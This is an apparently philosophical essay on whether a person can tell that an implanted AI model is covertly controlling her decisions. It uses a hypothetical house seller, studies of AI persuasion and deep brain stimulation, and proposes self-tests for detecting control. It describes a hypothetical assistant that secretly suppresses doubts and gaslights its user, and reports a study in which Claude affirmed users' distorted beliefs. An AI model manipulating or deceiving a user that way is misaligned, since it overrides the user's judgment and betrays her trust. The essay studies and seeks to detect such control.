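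The suggestions also differ from an electrode in that they can contain reasons. Science News gives the example of a suggestion that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader can check that claim and reject it. To that extent, the assistant persuaded people through their own judgment, even though most of them didn't realise that it had persuaded them.

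Warnings sometimes restore people's doubts, but not always. Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift in opinion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, 2,144 people in the United States discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that its training data favoured the opposing political party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* also reports a benefit from telling people that an AI system makes mistakes.

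These results may be compatible. Someone arguing with a chatbot knows which claims come from the chatbot, so after a warning she knows which ones to distrust. Someone writing with an autocomplete tool sees the suggestion inside her own sentence and may soon think of the idea as hers. She might then agree that the tool is biased but see no reason to doubt her own opinion. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, a general warning about her assistant would not help Mara much.

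An AI system can also leave a mistake in place by agreeing with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at 12 faces and judged whether they were mostly happy or mostly sad. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33 per cent of trials when the system disagreed with them, but on only 0.3 per cent when it agreed. It is usually sensible to be reassured by agreement. We can't tell from these figures whether the agreement weakened people's doubts or merely gave them no new ones.

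Reassurance plays a large part in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive study of what happens outside the laboratory. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

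The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgments or lead her to act against her values. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

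Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by telling them they were right. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Some of these users asked, "am I crazy?", and Claude's answer gave them a reason to drop that doubt. Users rarely tested such beliefs against reality. Most users who adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation and expressed no regret.

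Other users did express regret after sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They later wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". If they remembered correctly, they had felt a doubt and sent the message anyway. In terms of the model, Claude's help may have raised the threshold at which they acted on a doubt without weakening the doubt itself. But after a message has gone badly, people can also remember a faint unease as a clear warning.

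Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Those in which the user had acted against her values got a much lower share, probably because the signs of such action often included regret. People can therefore be pleased with a conversation that has misled them if they haven't realized it.

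This study does not establish that Claude suppresses doubts, because it had no comparison group and some users might have become just as certain without Claude. Many came looking for confirmation, and perhaps wanted to be rid of their doubts. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could detect harm only if the user revealed it there, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The method is also least likely to detect suppression when it is complete, because a user who no longer has a doubt has no reason to mention it.

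### What would show that selective suppression is possible

All this evidence concerns broad changes, such as greater confidence about dots or a different opinion on standardised tests. The review *Neurofeedback* describes some precedent for a narrower change, in which researchers trained people to like or dislike particular faces they had felt neutral about. Their feelings towards faces not used in the training didn't change. If a similar technique worked on doubts, it might weaken someone's worries about one subject without affecting their other worries.

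To test whether a system can weaken doubts without the person noticing, researchers could ask volunteers to check invented contracts that contain two kinds of fault, late payment and hidden fees. They would first confirm that the volunteers doubted both kinds about equally, for example by giving each a 0.5 probability of being a fault. The system would then suppress doubts about one kind, chosen at random, without offering any arguments. For each clause, volunteers would estimate the probability that it was faulty, decide whether to object, explain the clause in their own words and say how much they would mind its consequences. They would earn more for accurate estimates, so they would have no reason to hide a doubt. At the end, they would bet on which kind of fault the system had targeted.

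Suppose the system targeted late payment. The experiment would show selective suppression if the volunteers' average doubt about late payment fell to 0.25 while their doubt about hidden fees stayed at 0.5, and if they still understood the late-payment clauses and still minded waiting a year for their money. Their bets would also have to be no better than chance, and their doubts would have to return when the system was off. A comparison group with a fake system should show no change.

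Other results would suggest different explanations. If both kinds of doubt fell, the system might only have made people more relaxed. If they could no longer explain the clause, the system might have distracted them. If they stopped minding the wait, it would have changed their motives. If their estimates stayed at 0.5 but they stopped objecting, it would have raised their threshold for objecting.

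Even a clear success would fall short of what Mara's assistant does. The researchers would have chosen the kind of fault in advance and could have trained the system on it for days, whereas the assistant has to recognise a new objection and weaken it after she reads the clause and before she decides. Lu and Miao note that the type of scanning Cortese's team used can cover the whole brain but is slow to register changes, while the implants that respond within half a second rely on much narrower signals. To show that a system could do what the assistant does, researchers would need to use a clause that was new to both the volunteer and the system, and the volunteer's doubt would have to fall the first time she read it.

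## Is a feeling of resistance evidence if the system may have produced it?

A feeling of resistance is evidence that nothing is controlling a person only if control would make the feeling less likely. Researchers have slightly changed people's confidence, apparently without their noticing, but nobody has shown that a system can suppress one particular doubt. Suppose Mara's assistant could. If she reads the clause about late payment and feels a strong urge to refuse, she may be reassured that it isn't controlling her, because an assistant that suppressed her doubts would have prevented the urge. But an assistant could also produce a feeling of resistance that has no effect on whether she signs.

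### The likelihood ratio

Suppose Mara reads in a recall notice that one in five implants of her model runs software that interferes with its owner's decisions, so she starts with a probability of 0.2 that hers does. She then thinks back to a clause she read last week, which her lawyer has since told her is bad. She knows from long experience that, without interference, she feels resistance to a bad request 80 per cent of the time.

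To work out what her resistance shows, she also needs the probability that she would feel it if the assistant were controlling her. Dividing this by 0.8 gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 counts against control, a ratio above 1 counts in favour of it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. She multiplies the ratio by the odds she started with, where $C$ stands for control and $R$ for feeling resistance:

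$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose control would cut her chance of feeling resistance from 0.8 to 0.1. If she felt resistance, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 1/8. Her starting odds of control were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4, so her new odds are 1/32, a probability of about 0.03. If she felt no resistance, the ratio is 0.9 (the chance of not feeling it under control) divided by 0.2 (the chance without control), or 4.5, and the probability of control rises to about 0.53.

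The table shows how the result changes if control affects her resistance differently.

| Chance of resisting a bad request under control | Probability of control if she resists | Probability of control if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The first row describes doubt suppression. The second fits movement override and standby override if neither affects her thinking before she has decided. She would then object as often as ever, so she can't infer from an objection whether the assistant could overrule it. The last row describes produced resistance, where feeling resistance is slight evidence that the assistant is controlling her, so she should be more reassured if she feels none than if she feels some.

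Mara doesn't know which row applies to her. If she thinks a controlling assistant is equally likely to suppress resistance or produce it, she can use the average of 0.1 and 0.95. The probability of control then falls to about 0.14 if she resists and rises to about 0.37 if she doesn't, so resistance is still mildly reassuring. But a designer who understood this calculation could make her resistance worthless as evidence by having the assistant suppress her real doubts and add false ones often enough that she still resisted 80 per cent of bad requests.

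The calculation also depends on what the lawyer told her. If Mara doesn't know whether a clause is bad, feeling no resistance is weaker evidence of control, because the clause may have been fine. Suppose half the requests she gets are bad, she normally resists 10 per cent of the good ones, and a controlling assistant would make her resist only 10 per cent of either kind. Feeling no resistance would then raise the probability of control to only about 0.29. Someone whose doubts are suppressed will often be in this position, because she would have relied on those doubts to discover that the clause was bad.

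### A demon that corrupts reasons

These figures come from Mara's own reasoning, which the assistant might also affect. Suppose it made her take the recall notice less seriously, so that she started from 0.02 instead of 0.2. Feeling no resistance to a clause she knew was bad would then raise the probability of control to only about 0.08, and she could find little to worry about even if she did every step of the arithmetic correctly.

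The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer described an extreme version of this problem in 2010, and *The Debasing Demon* (Tana, 2025) surveys the debate that followed. Descartes imagined a demon that gives people false beliefs. Schaffer's "debasing demon" can leave a person's beliefs true but corrupts their basis, the reasons for which she holds them. For example, a man looks down and believes that he has hands. The demon has made him believe this as a blind guess, but it seems to him that he believes it because he sees them. His belief is true, but because it is a guess, it isn't knowledge.

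The debasing demon threatens even beliefs that Descartes' demon could not. Descartes thought a deceived person could still be certain that she was thinking and therefore existed, but the debasing demon could make her believe even this only as a guess. It could do the same to her beliefs about arithmetic. So Mara might correctly conclude that the probability of control is 0.03 and seem to have worked it out, when she believes it only because the assistant made her feel sure. People sometimes mistake their own reasons without any demon. Tana gives implicit bias as an example, as when an employer sincerely thinks he rejected an applicant because of her CV but was put off by her accent.

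In *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015), Earl Conee accepts that such a demon is possible but argues that this gives us no additional reason to think we lack knowledge. He says we still have evidence from memory and perception that our beliefs have a proper basis. Tana replies that the demon could corrupt our use of this evidence too.

In *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible on any plausible account of basing a belief on a reason. On one such account, Mara bases a belief on a reason if she thinks the reason is a good one for holding that belief. So if she thinks her arithmetic supports 0.03, her belief is based on the arithmetic, and the demon can't secretly replace that basis with a guess.

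Even if Bondy and Carter are right, this would not help Mara much. The assistant might have made her think a bad reason was a good one, and the belief she based on it would be unreliable. Conee's reply is more useful to someone who has only imagined the demon, because imagining it gives them no reason to think it exists. Mara has received a recall notice, which gives her some reason to suspect the assistant.

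### Evidence about one's own thinking

The notice is evidence about how well she can judge the clause, not about whether the clause is bad. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) describes a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, or oxygen deprivation, which impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling fine, or even more confident than usual. Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she is unaffected and got it right.

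The same applies to very simple reasoning. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines taking part in an experiment and solving a practice puzzle: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people almost always get such puzzles wrong, without feeling any different. He becomes much less confident in his answer, although the drug has no bearing on the puzzle itself.

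A friend who knew about the puzzle and the coffee but hadn't drunk any would have no reason to doubt the answer. Higher-order evidence can therefore affect one person and not another, even if they have the same information. If Mara and her lawyer both read the recall notice, Mara has reason to doubt her opinion of the clause, but the lawyer doesn't.

Christensen points out a drawback of taking such evidence seriously. Someone who has reasoned perfectly, but has strong evidence that she hasn't, must give up some confidence in a conclusion that her other evidence supports. If Mara was right to object to the clause, the notice might make her less sure of her objection. But that doesn't mean she should sign. The pilot shouldn't set off for Hawaii just because she no longer trusts her calculation. If Mara can't tell whether to trust her resistance, she can usually wait, and signing next week would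 be much easier than getting the house back.

The comparison with the pilot is imperfect, though, because Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia doesn't affect how the pilot reasons about the news that she may be hypoxic. Mara can't assume that the assistant leaves this part of her reasoning alone. Suppose she knows that it makes her believe she is free when it is controlling her, and controlled when it isn't. If she concludes that she is free, that is a sign that she is controlled, but once she accepts that she is controlled, that is a sign that she is free. Christensen describes a similar device that makes people wrong about the state of their own brains, and says it isn't clear what someone wearing it should believe.

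### Possible control and probable control

It is always possible that something is secretly controlling a person's thoughts, and if that possibility were enough to undermine her judgments, nobody could ever trust their own mind. Vavova (2016) explains in *Irrelevant Influences* why it isn't enough. She imagines a volunteer who reads data on pet therapy and is convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell him that they showed half the volunteers hidden images that made them misread the data, but they won't say whether he was one of them.

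The volunteer can't reasonably reply that because pet therapy works and he believes it does, he must have been in the lucky half. But an experimenter who also believes in pet therapy can dismiss the thought that someone showed her hidden images. Someone might have, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer has evidence of a 50 per cent chance.

Vavova proposes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on her original case for it. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that a person must have independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken, because nobody could meet it if a sceptic questioned all their beliefs at once. If Mara had only read about mind control in a novel, she wouldn't need to prove that her implant was harmless before trusting her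 opinion of a contract. The recall notice, however, makes control probable enough to take seriously.

Independence also explains why the lawyer was important in the calculation. The lawyer's opinion lets Mara check her objection without relying on the feeling she is checking. If she relied on her own opinion that the clause was bad, and then took comfort from having objected to it, her objection would seem correct to her even if the assistant had produced it.

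Elga and Vavova disagree about whether some influences on a person's beliefs should make the person less confident in them. Both discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later realised that Oxford students tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Elga thinks Cohen should worry if Oxford made him break his own standards of reasoning, for instance by trusting his teachers too much. But if Oxford gave him different standards and he applied them correctly, Elga thinks he has no special reason to be less confident. Vavova holds that he should become less confident if the question has a correct answer and he had no independent reason to think Oxford was better at finding it.

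Doubt suppression resembles the first version of Cohen's story, because the assistant keeps Mara from objecting to the clause when, by her own standards, she should. Motive shaping is more like the second version, because she reasons correctly from the values the assistant has given her. Elga was writing about standards for assessing evidence, but if we extended his view to values, Mara could keep her new ones even after learning where they came from.

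Vavova's approach seems better here. The assistant set those values to get a signature, so Mara has a reason to distrust them that doesn't depend on the values themselves. However, caring less about the house could be a mistake only if there is a correct answer to how much it should matter to her. If there isn't, she can still complain that the assistant bypassed her judgment.

Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The person may still have reason to act on the worry. If the probability of control is only 0.03, Mara can reasonably keep her opinion of the clause and still have someone examine the implant.

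### Why some self-trust survives

If Mara has positive evidence of control and concludes that she should distrust all her reasoning, she must also distrust the reasoning that led her to that conclusion. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, calls this a kind of paradox and leaves it unresolved. The paradox suggests that she can't consistently reason her way to total self-distrust, but it doesn't show that her reasoning works. The assistant could be controlling all her thoughts even if she could never coherently conclude that it was. The paradox also doesn't rule out more limited distrust, such as the pilot doubting her fuel calculation while trusting her reading of the altimeter.

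Another reply is that nobody can deliberate without some self-trust. If Mara rejected all her judgments, she couldn't decide whether to sign the contract or have the implant removed. She couldn't even defer to the assistant on principle, since she would be relying on her own judgment that it deserved trust. Spear follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who points out that people can't show their faculties to be reliable without using them. They have to start by trusting themselves, although they can lose that trust if, say, their memories keep contradicting one another.

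But needing to trust something doesn't make it reliable. A climber's only rope may still break. The reply does support limiting distrust to what the evidence covers. If the recall notice concerns financial decisions, Mara has good reason to get a second opinion on the contract, but so far she has no reason to doubt her judgment of her friends.

Mara can also ask whether an objection is correct, whatever caused it. Even if the assistant made her uneasy about the clause, the buyer could still delay payment for a year, and she can work out what that would cost her. This is the most useful of the replies because it gives her an alternative to obeying her resistance or ignoring it.

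Her resistance can be evidence about the clause even when she isn't sure what caused it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the clause is bad. If the assistant weren't controlling her, she would resist a bad clause 80 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent of the time, so her resistance would raise the probability that the clause is bad to about 89 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant is in control, in which case it would make her resist 95 per cent of the time whether the clause was good or bad. If she resists, the probability that the clause is bad is still about 75 per cent. Her resistance would be no evidence about the clause only if she were certain that the assistant was in control.

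The reply has limits. If Mara rereads the clause with the same impaired judgment, she may repeat her mistake. Some objections are also hard to put into words, so she may have little to examine beyond a bad feeling about the buyer. If the assistant has suppressed her objection completely, she has nothing to examine. Even if she confirms that an objection to the contract is correct, she may still not know who is in control.

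### Self-distrust as a means of control

If people should become less confident when they have evidence that their judgment is impaired, then someone who wants to control them can supply that evidence. In the 1944 film *Gas Light*, which Spear discusses, Gregory does this to his wife, Paula. He secretly searches the attic of her house for her aunt's jewels, and when he lights the gas lamps there, the lights in the rest of the house dim. Paula notices this and hears footsteps, but he says she is imagining things. He also moves objects so that she seems to have hidden or stolen them and then forgotten. She gradually stops trusting her own mind.

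The term "gaslighting" comes from this story. In Kate Abramson's account, which Spear largely accepts, a gaslighter tries to destroy the other person's ability to disagree with him by leaving her no standpoint from which to do so. Abramson thinks he does this mainly through manipulation, such as hinting that he will leave her, rather than by offering reasons. Spear replies that the gaslighter's efforts can work only if she trusts him to see the situation better than she does. She then has to weigh her trust in him against her trust in herself, even though her reliability is what they disagree about.

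An assistant could do this to Mara without suppressing any of her doubts. When she objected to the clause, it could tell her that her unease was a side effect of the implant and that she should ignore it. In the last calculation, her resistance raised the probability that the clause was bad from 0.5 to 0.75. If she became certain that the assistant had produced the feeling, that probability would return to 0.5. She would still feel the resistance just as strongly, but she would no longer count it as evidence against the clause.

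The assistant could also support the claim by making her uneasy about her friends' invitations, the plumber's bill and what to have for lunch. After a few weeks of pointless objections, she would have good evidence that her resistance meant very little, and she might then ignore a real objection to the contract.

Mara therefore needs to distinguish an honest warning from gaslighting, although the message in both cases would be that she shouldn't trust herself. *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill, 2024) discusses Kirk-Giannini's theory that a gaslighter does not know that what he says is true, or that his target is incompetent in the way he suggests. An accurate recall notice from a manufacturer that had tested its implants wouldn't count as gaslighting on this theory, but Mara can't tell the difference from the message alone.

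Spear suggests that people should accept that their judgment is broadly defective only if they have evidence that it is, and never just to save a relationship or avoid an argument. If Mara gave in because she was tired of arguing with the assistant, she would have no more reason to distrust herself than before. But if several doctors diagnosed her with early Alzheimer's disease and her family reminded her of specific lapses, she should take this seriously, while distrusting herself only as far as the evidence supports. Spear also draws on Robert Pasnau's argument that self-trust is valuable in itself, so a person may reasonably keep her own view despite some contrary evidence.

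The rule doesn't protect everyone. Spear accepts that a skilful gaslighter could fabricate evidence so good that an objective assessment from the victim's point of view would go against her. Paula may have been reasoning well from what Gregory let her see. *Are you gaslighting me?* notes that people who know what gaslighting is may still suffer from it, though they can name what is happening to them.

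An assistant that controls Mara's information could make her position worse by persuading her not to trust her lawyer or her brother either. Rietdijk argues in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* that some political rhetoric works similarly, leaving people isolated and unable to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

The assistant can't consistently use the implant's faults to discredit only Mara's objections. If the implant's software can give her false unease about a contract, it might also give her false trust in the assistant. So when the assistant tells her to ignore her resistance and rely on its advice, she has reason to doubt her confidence in that advice too. She should take the contract to someone who doesn't have the implant.

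## What a person could test from the inside

Mara could run tests over weeks or months and look for patterns in what she does, rather than rely on a single feeling of resistance. But a test can reveal control only if the assistant's control changes what she is likely to observe. If a designer made everything she saw, felt and remembered exactly as likely with control as without it, no test could tell her whether she was being controlled, because the test's result would also be something she observed.

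A real assistant would probably leave some differences, and statisticians can measure how useful they are. Take any set of results that Mara's test might produce, and compare how probable it is with control and without it. The largest gap for any such set is called the total variation distance, $d$. If $d$ is 0, every result is equally likely either way. If it is 1, every possible result occurs in only one of the two situations. If Mara starts out thinking that control is as likely as not, the best guess she can make after the test is right with probability

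$$\frac{1+d}{2}$$

Suppose she would object to 80 per cent of bad requests if she were free and 70 per cent if the assistant were controlling her, so $d$ is 0.1. If she has only one request to go on, and her lawyer has told her it is bad, her best strategy is to conclude that she is free if she objected and controlled if she didn't. This is right 80 per cent of the time if she is free and 30 per cent if she is controlled, which averages 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

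She can tell more reliably with more requests. After 200 bad ones, she would expect about 160 objections if she were free and 140 if she were controlled. If she concluded that she was controlled whenever she counted 150 or fewer, she would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time in either situation. But at one bad request a week, the test would take nearly four years. The table shows how quickly the test improves as control has a larger effect on how often she objects.

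| Objects to bad requests if free | Objects if controlled | $d$ | Best accuracy from one request | Requests needed for about 5 per cent error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% | No number is enough |
| 80% | 70% | 0.1 | 55% | About 200 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 70% | About 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 85% | About 4 |

These figures assume that the requests are independent, that the assistant doesn't change its behaviour while Mara is counting, and that someone else has told her which requests are bad. The lawyer's opinion is an uncontrolled channel, a source of information about Mara that the assistant cannot alter. She could try at least five tests, each of which depends on such a channel.

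### Comparing herself with what she wrote earlier

Before she gets the implant, Mara could answer questions about what matters to her and leave the answers with her lawyer. Concrete choices would be more useful than general descriptions. For example, she might write that she wouldn't sell the house for less than a certain sum, or that she would rather work two more years than lose the garden. A year later she would answer the same questions without seeing her old answers, and the lawyer would compare the two sets.

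The paper in the lawyer's safe is the channel that the assistant doesn't control. If Mara kept her answers in files that the assistant managed, it could rewrite them. She also has to write them before any interference starts, or the record will include the effects of that interference.

The test is best suited to motive shaping, but it shows only that her values have changed, which can also happen for ordinary reasons, such as losing a job or falling in love with somebody who lives abroad. She could get a rough idea of how much people change anyway by asking a few friends without implants to answer the questions a year apart. She should also decide in advance how large a change would make her suspicious. Otherwise she will judge her old answers by her new values and may dismiss them as sentimental.

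Doubt suppression could pass this test, since it leaves her values unchanged. People may also fail to report a change that others can see. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), Pham, Solbakk and colleagues gave patients questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The 31 patients who adequately completed one questionnaire both times described themselves as less persistent than before. On another, about impulsiveness, 20 patients reported no significant change, but the 17 relatives who also filled it in thought the patients had become less likely to think before acting.

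This is weak evidence that the patients missed something, because Pham and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, and the patients' and relatives' ratings did not differ significantly. But it does suggest a problem with general self-descriptions. Someone who thinks ahead less than she used to may still think of herself as careful, which is a reason to record specific choices.

### Choices planted by a friend

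A friend could mix some clauses of her own into the papers Mara has to read. Beforehand, the friend lists which of her clauses are bad and seals the list in an envelope, so that it is outside the AI system's control. She opens the envelope after Mara has judged them all.

If Mara knows the right answers, she can detect an assistant that she couldn't detect by counting her objections. Suppose half the clauses are bad, and she normally objects to 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones, or 45 per cent overall. An assistant could suppress these objections and make her object to a random 45 per cent of clauses instead. She would object just as often, so $d$ is 0 for her count of objections. But with the friend's list she can count how many clauses she judged correctly. Normally she would get 85 per cent right, and under this assistant only 50 per cent. About 18 planted clauses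 would be enough to keep both error rates near 5 per cent.

Someone needs to have measured Mara's normal performance before she got the implant, because a low score could also mean that she was tired or had never been good at contracts. The right answers should also reflect Mara's own standards. If her friend marks a clause as bad because the friend would hate to lose the garden, but Mara has never liked gardening, they can't learn anything from her wrong answer. The friend could consult Mara's written values when deciding which clauses are bad.

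The test fails if the assistant recognises the planted clauses and leaves them alone. Mara mustn't know which ones they are, since the assistant may have access to whatever she knows. Even then, an assistant trying to get one particular signature has no reason to interfere with anything except that sale. So the friend would have to make her clauses look like part of the sale, perhaps by having the buyer's solicitor send them.

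### Switching the assistant off at random

The third test compares Mara's responses with the assistant on and off. Her lawyer prepares 20 bad contracts, one for each of 20 days. A technician picks ten of the days at random, switches the assistant off on those days and keeps the schedule secret from Mara and the lawyer. Mara reads each contract, and the lawyer records whether she objects.

Suppose she objects on 8 of the 10 off days and 2 of the 10 on days. If the assistant made no difference, she would have objected on the same ten days under any schedule, and the technician's random choice just happened to put eight of them among the off days. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten days out of 20, and 2,126 of them would put eight or more of her objections on off days. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore

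$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}}=\frac{2126}{184756}\approx 0.012$$

This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which is appropriate if Mara decided beforehand to look only for objections that disappear when the assistant is on. If she also suspected that the assistant was producing objections, she should count equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to about 0.023. Neither number is the probability that she is free, which she would have to calculate from her starting odds and a likelihood ratio, as she did for her feeling of resistance.

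Still, it would be good evidence that the assistant was making her object to bad contracts less often. Twenty days are enough only because the difference is so large. If she had objected on eight days with the assistant off and seven with it on, the same calculation would give 0.5, and she would have learned almost nothing.

The test relies on a schedule of on and off days that the assistant does not control, and on some independent way to confirm that the assistant is really off. The technician should measure the implant's electrical output instead of trusting a status light that the implant controls. The test can also fail if the effects of an on day last into the following off day. In the confidence experiment by Cortese and colleagues, most of the change remained a week after training. Longer off periods would help with this, but not with permanent changes to her values. If the assistant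 detects the test and stops interfering on the on days, her objections will be the same on both kinds of day.

### What happens when doctors switch the current off

Doctors have used the same method to test whether deep brain stimulation relieves depression. The review *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum* describes a trial by Bergfeld and others, in which 16 patients had periods of real and sham stimulation after a year of treatment. Their average score on a standard depression scale, where higher scores mean worse depression, was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports 95 per cent confidence intervals of 9.8 to 17.4 with it on and 20.6 to 25.6 with it off. Only patients whom the treatment had helped got worse without it. So comparing on and off periods can reveal a large effect on someone's mental state with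 few participants.

Results vary on whether patients can tell when the current is on. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, five of six patients guessed correctly in one comparison and four of five in another. They recognised the return of their symptoms, or mild side effects they had felt earlier while doctors were adjusting the device. But in *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression*, patients guessed no better than chance. One patient improved so much on sham stimulation that he or she was convinced it was real. Another received real stimulation, felt no immediate benefit and was convinced it was a sham.

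In *Affective modulation of the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus*, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder couldn't tell whether their stimulation was on or off when researchers tested them four hours after setting it.

Weaker stimulation from outside the skull gives similar results. In *Blinding integrity of dorsomedial prefrontal intermittent theta burst stimulation in depression*, Bengtsson, Frick and Gingnell (2023) studied 49 patients who received real or sham magnetic pulses. After one session, 74 per cent guessed correctly which they had received, but by the end of treatment only 56 per cent did. In *Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over S1 Differentially Modulates Proprioceptive Accuracy*, 45 people received a weak current through the scalp in one session and a sham in another. They correctly identified the real current 49 per cent of the time and the sham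 42 per cent of the time. Their certainty averaged just over 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 in both sessions.

The depressed patients who guessed well seem to have used their mood or a side effect as a clue. Doubt suppression might give Mara neither clue, so she shouldn't rely on guessing which days it was on. She should count her objections instead and leave the schedule sealed until the end.

Switching a device off can also be dangerous. In the trial where most patients guessed correctly, researchers cut the off period to four weeks for two people because their depression had severely worsened. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of a few patients with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after surgeons removed their stimulators. If Mara's implant also treated an illness, she would need a way to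 switch off the assistant's influence on her decisions without stopping the treatment.

### Deciding with the current off

A person can also use an off period to decide about the device itself. Pugh and colleagues' patient, who had to choose between mania and being bedridden, did this. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported his case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). He was 62 and had received stimulation for Parkinson's disease for three years. While manic, he had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts.

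No stimulation setting gave him both a clear mind and a working body. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin between mania and immobility had narrowed as his disease progressed. His doctors considered him competent when he was off stimulation, and in that state he chose the psychiatric ward over a nursing home. They then had him legally committed, as he wished.

This procedure has two advantages for someone in Mara's position. The patient could judge the stimulated state while he wasn't in it, and other people checked that he was competent at the time. But he was also bedridden when he decided, which may have made movement matter more to him than to a man who could walk. So turning the stimulation off removed its influence on his judgment but didn't make his judgment neutral. Turning it off would have helped Carl even less, since he felt much the same with his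 device off and no longer knew which version of himself to trust.

Vooijs and colleagues mention a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator didn't treat her illness but made her clearly happier. She asked to keep it on. If she asked only while the current was making her happy, her doctors couldn't tell whether she valued the happiness or asked only because she was happy. They could ask her again after the stimulator had been off for a while. If she still wanted it on, her request would be more convincing, although she might just miss feeling happy, as someone who has quit smoking misses cigarettes.

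### What other people notice

Mara could ask people who know her well whether she has changed. Their memories and observations would give her evidence that the assistant doesn't control, provided they don't have the implant and the assistant doesn't manage their contact with her.

Studies of Parkinson's patients suggest that relatives notice changes patients don't report, though the evidence is modest. In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation in patients*, Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014) interviewed patients and caregivers a year after surgery. Six of 27 patients thought their own personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. Standard questionnaires did not reflect the changes patients perceived. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor*, Levy,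 Zurawel and colleagues (2023) followed 48 patients. Families' ratings of the patients' personality got worse after surgery, but the change fell just short of statistical significance.

Patients and their relatives sometimes disagree about the direction of a personality change. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 patients with stimulators and their close relatives to look back on how the patients had changed, typically over about four years. Eight patients said they had become more agreeable, a trait that includes helpfulness and trust. Seven relatives reported a decrease according to the results section, but only four according to the abstract. Patients and relatives differed significantly only on this trait. They largely agreed on others, for instance that patients had become less outgoing.

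A disagreement between a patient and his family doesn't show who is right. A man whose tremor has gone may feel more generous, while his wife, who has looked after him for ten years, notices that he no longer thanks her. Relatives may also blame the device for a change that has another cause. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a study of 11 patients and their caregivers in which personality changes were most pronounced when associated with the disease's progression. For some patients, stimulation seemed to bring back the person they had been before the illness.

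Mara's brother could make similar mistakes, and he has his own reasons for wanting her to keep the house. A friend with no interest in the sale would be a better observer. Combining this test with the last one would be better still. The friend could talk to her every evening for a month, without knowing whether the assistant had been on that day, and write down how worried Mara seemed about the sale. Illness or a bad week at work would then affect on and off days about equally, and the friend's suspicions about the implant couldn't bias the comparison.

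Observers are most useful when the assistant changes how Mara behaves in general. They are much less useful if it weakens a single doubt one afternoon, because her friends would think she was happy to sell.

### Acting on an objection

The last test is to act on an objection and see whether anything changes. The next time Mara objects to something in the contract, she could put down the pen, leave the buyer's office and have her lawyer send a written refusal. The evidence is what happens in the world, such as whether the contract on the buyer's desk has her signature.

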